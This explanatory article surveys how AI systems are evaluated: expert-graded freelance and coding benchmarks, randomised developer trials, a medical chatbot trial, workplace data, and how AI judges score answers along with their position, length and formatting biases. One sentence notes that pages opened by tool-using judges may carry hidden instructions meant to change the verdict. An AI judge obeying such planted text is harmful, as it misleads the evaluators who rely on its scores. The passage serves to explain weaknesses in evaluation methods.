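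Three evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's. The system passes the project if most of them judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. Many failures were basic. Across the agents, 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

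By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for that model at high effort. The page also lists 17.9% for the model's predecessor Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be noise. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is a single project.

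The index leaves out work that requires teamwork or talking to the client, so the 41.3% doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI could do. It also leaves out back-end programming, which would not fit the evaluators' web-based platform and may suit AI systems better than video or architecture does.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weaker evidence of careful grading than it seems, because nearly every project failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate would be more informative now that the best model passes two projects in five. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

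Experts can also check whether an automatic test is strict enough. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which code goes into an open-source project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and 47 written by human programmers, without knowing who had written each one. Most of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and the projects had accepted the human changes years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

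Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did (95% interval about 19 to 29 points). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests despite breaking unrelated code or not properly fixing the bug.

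The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Randomised trials with programmers

Expert grading leaves out the person who uses the AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial at METR that included 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. They then recorded how long it took. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

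(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted for difficulty, using the programmers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. Without that adjustment the slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be a little harder. With it, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The slowdown is all the more surprising because using AI was optional even on the tasks where it was allowed, so the programmers could have stopped if they had recognised when it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suspect that overconfidence about AI contributed to the slowdown, along with unreliable AI output and the size of the projects, which averaged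 over a million lines of code. The participants also knew their code so well that an assistant had less to add.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
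| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimate for the original group changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as essentially unchanged. Neither of the newer estimates is clearly different from zero.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

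For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI cut five of them to two hours each and made no difference to the rest, the total would fall from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. But if the programmer withheld three of the tasks that AI does well, the other seven would take 70 hours by hand and 54 with AI, so the trial would measure a saving of only 23%.

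Timing was also a problem because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how much time the task had taken them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials that randomly assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. Those trials would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would probably make even more of them refuse to join.

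Asking people about the effect is much cheaper. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. AI tools have improved a lot since that trial, so real gains may well have grown, but a survey can't show by how much.

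### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it was far larger in a British trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults descriptions of a patient at home, drawn from ten scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

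When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that ratio implies a success rate of about 47% in the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

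The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message described only some of the relevant symptoms, and in nine of those 16 the user never added more. Second, users had trouble choosing which of the chatbots' suggestions to write down. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were 39% correct, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than chance.

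The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' accuracy on medical exam questions about the same conditions had almost no relation to how well people did when using the models. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

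The participants were imagining someone else's illness, and a person who is really in pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old now. A newer chatbot that asks more questions before answering could narrow the gap, but better medical knowledge alone would help little, since the models already had nearly all the knowledge the task required.

### Measures from actual use

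In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

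Comparing the two dates can't show how much of the increase came from AI, because other things at the company also changed. He and colleagues used the fact that developers began using AI in different months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose AI use has not changed go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect of AI is then a 1.25-fold increase (1.5 divided by 1.2). The method assumes that without AI the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as those colleagues' output.

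By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times the original level by April 2026. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Productive developers also build up AI use faster, which may exaggerate the gain that came with further use. Two other statistical methods compare developers only with colleagues who have not yet started using AI. They give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time. They estimate that AI's total effect was to multiply the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the increase that everyone shared was also due to AI.

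The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. However, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread from 19% to 84%. A change is reversed only if someone notices a fault and considers it serious enough to undo, and fewer people were looking for problems. He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

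Other workplace data is less reassuring. According to *Vibe Coding*, the measurement firm Faros AI found in May 2026 that individual gains had persisted across 22,000 developers, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. Bugs per developer may have risen simply because each developer was writing more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain this way, although larger pull requests might account for some of it.

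### Why laboratory and field results differ

In most of these studies the benchmark gives a rosier picture than the field, but the difference can go either way.

Benchmark scores and real-world results differ partly because of the people using the system. In the medical trial, most of the models' medical knowledge never made it into the users' answers. In programming, users may improve the results, because they can send back a rejected change with an explanation, which METR's maintainers could not do. A programmer might also gladly finish a task that a model has left 80% done, while a benchmark would score that work as zero.

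Benchmarks also don't show how a task fits into a longer process. If writing code takes up a fifth of the time between an idea and its release, an AI system that halves the writing time shortens the whole process by only 10%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so code had to wait for review or go through with less scrutiny. But a workplace can gain in ways that no benchmark measures. The largest increase there, about 86%, was among managers, many of whom had written little code before.

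Benchmarks also miss some aspects of quality and mismeasure others. METR's maintainers turned down much of the code that had passed the automatic tests. Such tests can also make a model's score too low by rejecting working solutions, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 bug reports, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

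The choice of tasks may matter most. AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer code and by a statistically insignificant 12% in code from before 2022. This may help reconcile the company's gains with the results of METR's first trial, which used only mature projects. A benchmark of short, self-contained tasks will tend to overstate how much AI helps people who maintain old software.

The way a benchmark's tasks are selected can also make AI look worse. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 European professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions, each with a checklist of what a good answer should cover. They rewrote each item until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The best of the six models then tested, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, while human experts solved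 92.4% of a subset of 33. The comparison favours the humans because nobody removed questions that humans found easy, and because the experts who answered had also written the checklists.

### Cost, sample size and speed

Expert time is the main expense. GDPval takes around 2,000 hours of expert grading per model, with nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks and over an hour per comparison. In EuroExec, two experts graded the answers to each question and spent about five hours each, which adds up to more than 4,000 hours for six models.

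Arnal and colleagues think adding newer models to their results is increasingly infeasible, because they lose access to the experts. Hiring new experts doesn't solve the problem, since experts disagree too much for their scores to be interchangeable. When two experts ranked the same answers, they put a given pair in the same order only about two times in three (a correlation of about 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averages over hundreds of questions are much steadier, and the ten harshest experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the ten most lenient. But a new model could still score higher just because a new panel was more lenient. To correct for that, the new experts would have to regrade some of the old answers, which would cost more.

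People's time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. METR's first trial had 16 programmers, and its merge study had four maintainers. Even the medical trial, with 2,400 responses, covered only ten scenarios. Recruiting more participants would make the results for those ten more precise, but researchers would still learn little about how people would do with other illnesses.

Models also keep changing after a trial has tested them. The medical trial appeared in February 2026, but its most advanced model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. METR published its first trial within weeks of collecting the last data, but by early the next year it believed programmers had probably become faster with AI than that trial had found. A result about how people behave, such as patients leaving out symptoms, may hold longer than a success rate for a particular model, but confirming that it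 still holds takes another trial.

Patwardhan and colleagues tried to make grading cheaper by training a model to compare pieces of work as GDPval's experts do. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. The researchers made it available to others, but it can't grade all 220 tasks, and they still recommend using human experts to grade.

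## How an AI judge produces a score

AI judges came into wide use in 2023 to assess chatbots' long answers to open questions, which answer keys and word counts grade badly. A judge usually gives an answer a mark, such as 7 out of 10, or picks the better of two answers.

Human graders can assess such answers too, but they cost much more. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid raters $20 to judge answers to 20 two-part questions, or about 50 cents per verdict. A year later, 1,000 verdicts from an AI judge on the benchmark Arena-Hard cost about $20, or two cents each. At that price, a developer can test every new version of a model.

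### From the prompt to the score

The evaluator writes a prompt template once, and a program fills it in for each item. Zheng and colleagues used a template that instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order, length and names. The user's question comes next, followed by one or two answers, with labels marking where each starts and ends. The evaluator can add a reference answer or a rubric.

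Most templates put a short explanation before the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence only a verdict that comes after it. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes a judge that saves time by giving its scores first and explaining them only on request.

A program then has to find the verdict in the judge's text, so the template specifies a format, such as a single letter in double square brackets. In one test, GPT-4 always followed the format, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model, broke it in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the template. It often wrote an ordinary sentence saying which answer was better, which the program can't parse.

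Finally, the evaluator combines the verdicts. Marks usually become a mean, and pairwise verdicts become a win rate. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 20. Its win rate is 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win, but 67% if the evaluator leaves out ties. Two published win rates are therefore comparable only if they were calculated using the same rule for ties.

### One question in three formats

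In one question that Zheng and colleagues gave to GPT-4, a man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $280, but one assistant answered $115 and the other $295.

In a pairwise comparison, GPT-4 saw both answers and chose $295 as correct. In its explanation, it correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When the researchers asked it the question without showing it any answers, it got $280. A win rate would count this verdict as a win for the second assistant, although both assistants' answers were wrong.

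In single-answer grading, the judge marks one answer at a time, here from 1 to 10. It can give both wrong answers a low mark, which is impossible in a pairwise verdict. But a judge that repeated GPT-4's mistake would give $295 a high mark. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains the correct answer, $280, so the judge only has to notice that neither assistant's number matches it.

| Format | Verdicts per question for 50 models | Main drawbacks |
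|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1,225, if every pair meets once | Cost grows with the square of the number of models, and a win doesn't show that an answer is good |
| Single-answer grading | 50 | Small differences disappear, and marks may shift if the judge model changes |
| Reference-guided grading | 50 or 1,225, depending on which format it is added to | Somebody has to supply a trustworthy reference |

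A reference answer suits the bookshop question better than a request for a travel blog post, which has many good answers. The other two formats, marking one answer and comparing two, mostly agree. Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's marks into pairwise verdicts, which matched its direct comparisons 97% of the time when neither method gave a tie. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%, partly because two answers often get the same mark.

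### The 2023 study and its tests of weakness

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The study's best-known finding is that GPT-4 agreed with the raters over 80% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers also looked for ways to make AI judges fail.

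The first test was for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each opening question, and each judge compared them in both orders. For the second test, GPT-4 reworded the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information, and the researchers inserted each reworded list above the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the unpadded one.

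| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Fooled by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |

The first test was deliberately hard because the two answers were nearly identical. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. Position therefore matters most when two models are similar in quality, which is also when an evaluator most needs a judge. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by running every comparison in both orders and recording a win only if the same answer won both times. This doubles the number of judgments and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties.

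GPT-4 failed the padding test on two of 23 answers, but with such a small sample, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The other two judges each failed on 21, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

In the third test, GPT-4 compared two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, again in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Telling it to solve each problem before judging reduced this to 6. In one of the remaining failures, GPT-4 copied one model's faulty solution line by line and reached the same wrong number, although it solved the problem correctly when asked separately.

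The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the assistants' answers, and gave it that solution as a reference for judging. With the reference, it failed in 3 of 20 cases. The reference added no outside knowledge, so most of the original failures came from seeing the wrong answers rather than from being unable to do the maths. This method would not help with a problem that the judge can't solve.

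Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to determine whether the models had this bias. Later studies have measured all these biases in newer models.

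A higher score from an AI judge may not mean that a model knows more. Training the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected chatbot conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on the MMLU knowledge exam rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training had mostly taught the model to answer in a style that GPT-4, the MT-Bench judge, scored highly, and that users may like too.

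### Marks weighted by probability

AI judges tend to give the same few scores, so many answers of different quality tie. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that one number often dominates on a scale from 1 to 5, and that judges give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

Their solution uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible mark:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

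Suppose a judge assigns one summary a 70% probability of scoring 3 and a 30% probability of scoring 4, and assigns another a 70% probability of scoring 3 and a 30% probability of scoring 2. Both would normally get a 3, but the formula weights each score by its probability and gives them 3.3 and 2.7. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each text and used the share of runs that gave each score as an estimate of its probability.

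G-Eval also has the judge write its own grading steps from a description of the task and the criteria. On a set of news summaries, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ROUGE measures reached about 0.2. Most of the improvement over ROUGE came from using GPT-4 as the judge, because GPT-4 reached 0.50 without the weighting. The weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.35 to 0.40.

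Researchers still use the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. It has GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 100 and takes the weighted average.

### Win rates against a fixed baseline

A benchmark can compare each model with the same baseline model instead of comparing every pair of models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and revises AlpacaEval, which does this with 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge receives both models' answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give 60%. Both the judge and the baseline are versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

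Developers could raise their scores just by making answers longer. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but 64.3% when its prompt asks for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it asks for concise answers. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's verdicts with

P(win) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline, and d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s. Because tanh levels off, extra words matter less once an answer is much longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction, and φ and ψ set how strongly length and difficulty affect the tested model. Setting d to zero estimates the win rate if the answers had been equally long.

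After the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same changes to the prompt. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models an increase of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. To select them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They then drew 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with that of an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped,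 which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues calculate Bradley–Terry ratings from these verdicts.

Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, while MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. The choice of judge made a large difference. Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but 0.77 when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 0.71 when Llama 3 70B was. These correlations come from a group of models that ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, which is easier to rank than a few leading models with similar abilities.

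These benchmarks can saturate too. Once the leading models all beat the baseline in 95% of comparisons, the evaluator has to pick a stronger baseline and rerun all the comparisons.

### Rubrics and expert checklists

A judge that gives one overall mark has to decide how to weigh qualities such as accuracy and clarity. A rubric sets those weights in advance. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce a single overall score, from analytic ones, which the judge applies one criterion at a time. Analytic grading requires more model calls, with three judges and ten criteria taking 30 calls per answer. But it replaces a broad impression with simpler decisions, as *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) points out.

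OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a checklist for each one, with positive points for things a good reply should contain and negative points for harmful things. GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose the checklist for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A reply that recommends an ambulance and a drug but asks no questions earns 4 of 15 points, or 27%. A single overall mark might not have revealed the mistake, because the ambulance advice was good.

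Even with a detailed checklist, the score depends on the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single correction could make the two judges' scores comparable. The researchers therefore compared models only under the same judge. They also tested Gemma on 29,511 decisions, each made by two to five physicians. The physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion, and Gemma agreed with individual physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (F1 of 0.70 versus 0.67).

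How much a rubric helps depends on what it contains. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested AI judges on grading exams and found that small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, so the result is mainly evidence for reference-guided grading. It may not apply to tasks with no official answer, such as replying to an angry customer.

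Finer scales are harder for an AI judge to apply. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers. It agreed well with experts on yes-or-no decisions, but less well as the rubric added levels. It also matters who writes the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that rubrics written by language models can be worse than no rubric, and that extra computing time doesn't fix them. This is a problem for evaluators who want to spend less on experts, because writing the criteria is the step that most needs an expert.

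### Models trained as judges

Evaluators who use a company's model as a judge have to send the company their data, and the company may change or withdraw the model. A small model trained for judging avoids both problems. To build one, Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions, took pairs of answers mostly from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 grade the answers and explain its grades. They then trained models to reproduce GPT-4's grades. The training data included copies of the pairs with the two answers swapped, so that the judge would learn to ignore their order. The smallest version judges 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

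The trained judge also agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe this as better than the agreement between humans, which was at most 82% in Zheng and colleagues' study. But the first number measures how often the judge matches GPT-4, while the second measures how often people agree with each other. A judge that closely copies GPT-4 will also copy its mistakes, so agreement with GPT-4 can't show that the judge is more accurate than a person.

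Trained judges also become outdated as new models appear. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on pairs of older models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems, with one right and one wrong answer from the same model in each pair. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models.

On the same new answers, judges trained on recent material did better than the older judges, by up to 7.6 points, and they lost little accuracy on old answers. Newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that can't fully explain the older judges' lower accuracy on new answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points. A team that trains its own judge therefore has to keep retraining it, and testing it on questions from its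 training data will overstate its accuracy.

### Judges that use tools

The judges described so far see only what the evaluator puts in the prompt. If an agent writes that it has fixed a bug, such a judge can't run the program to check, and if a reply recommends a dose, the judge may not have the latest guideline. Some newer judges are agents themselves. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how they choose a check, such as running the code or searching for a source, add the result to their notes, and then either continue checking or give a verdict. Some follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each one based on earlier results. Running code and searching are the most common tools.

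The survey compares five agentic judges with three that only reason about the text. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the other four scored 45% to 52%. The three non-agentic judges scored 64.6% to 67.7%. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best non-agentic judge scored 73.9%.

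These results show that adding tools doesn't automatically make a judge better, but they are a poor test of how useful tools are. The benchmarks give judges pairs of finished answers, and judges can assess many of these without looking anything up. The judges also use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

Each check adds time and cost and creates new ways for the judge to fail. The judge may misread a search result and cite it in support of a wrong verdict. A web page or file it opens may also contain hidden instructions meant to change the verdict.

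### How leading laboratories use AI judges

Anthropic's 2026 guide to testing agents recommends grading with code where possible and using AI judges for qualities that code can't capture. In its refund example, an AI judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The guide advises developers to grade each quality in a separate call, let the judge answer "unknown" when it lacks information, and check its grades against those of human experts.

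OpenAI publishes scores that depend on AI judges. Its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from 2025, includes HealthBench results judged by GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* used those results for comparison. For GDPval, however, OpenAI still recommends human graders.

Developers also use judges' verdicts to reward models during training and to choose which AI-written text to train on. You et al. warn that a judge's systematic errors can then shape the model being trained.

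## Systematic errors of AI judges

Some of an AI judge's mistakes are random and mostly cancel out over a thousand verdicts. Systematic mistakes push the score in the same direction every time, so a larger test narrows the score's margin of error without removing the bias. Tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023 found several systematic errors. In newer judges, the size of these errors, and sometimes their direction, depends on the judge and on how researchers measure them.

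### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers usually outputs a label, such as A or B. It may lean towards one label, or towards whichever answer comes first. Showing the judge the same answer twice can isolate this bias, because any preference must then come from position. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports this test on five judges released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each judge, the shares of verdicts for the first and second answer differed by at most 4 percentage points.

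Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a much larger effect using four families of open models from 2024 as judges. The judges saw pairs of different answers in both orders and picked different winners in the two orders for 55.4% of pairs, or 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Indecision alone can't explain rates this high, because if a judge picks one answer with probability p regardless of order, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

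The two results are compatible. Soumik's judges were mostly newer and could declare a tie, which is the obvious response to two identical texts. A judge can pass that test and still be swayed by the order when the answers differ but are hard to rank. Stronger models also still show position bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that all nine judges in one test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaned towards answer A although the prompt warned against it.

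Running each comparison in both orders to correct for position bias, as Zheng and colleagues propose, doubles the number of judgments and can leave many ties. Suppose a judge compares two models on 100 prompts. It picks model A in both orders 30 times, picks model B in both orders 15 times, and changes its verdict 55 times, which count as ties. A's win rate is 67% if the evaluator leaves out the ties, but 57.5% if each counts as half a win. The judge may have slightly preferred A in many of those 55 cases, and treating them as ties discards that preference along with the position bias.

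Whether the extra ties help depends on the test. Soumik measured how often judges agreed with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, where people sometimes voted for a tie, and on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
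| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Every judge did slightly better with swapping on MT-Bench and worse on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. A better prompt can reduce ties. With Claude Sonnet 4, 32.8% of MT-Bench comparisons ended in a tie with swapping alone, and 12.5% did when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

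Evaluators who can see the judge's probabilities can average them across the two orders instead of recording a tie. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the average of 65% still favors that answer.

### Length and style

Long, neatly formatted answers are often better than short, plain ones, so a judge may have learned to treat appearance as a sign of quality. To isolate the effect of appearance, researchers change how an answer looks but keep its content the same. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. In a separate set of pairs, one version used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted version minus the share favoring the other.

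| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the length scores could be as large as 0.28, so the negative scores may be noise. Most of the formatting scores are too large to be noise. Every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose it only 57% of the time, so easier reading probably doesn't fully justify the judges' preference.

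AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates correct for answer length after judging. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a fitted curve shows that its longer answers multiply those odds by 1.25. The corrected odds are 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2 to 1, which is a win rate of about 55%.

This correction takes very little computation because it needs no new verdicts, but like Arena's style control, it can penalise useful detail. The evaluator also has to fit a new curve for each judge, because a correction that suits Llama would unfairly penalise long answers judged by GPT-4o.

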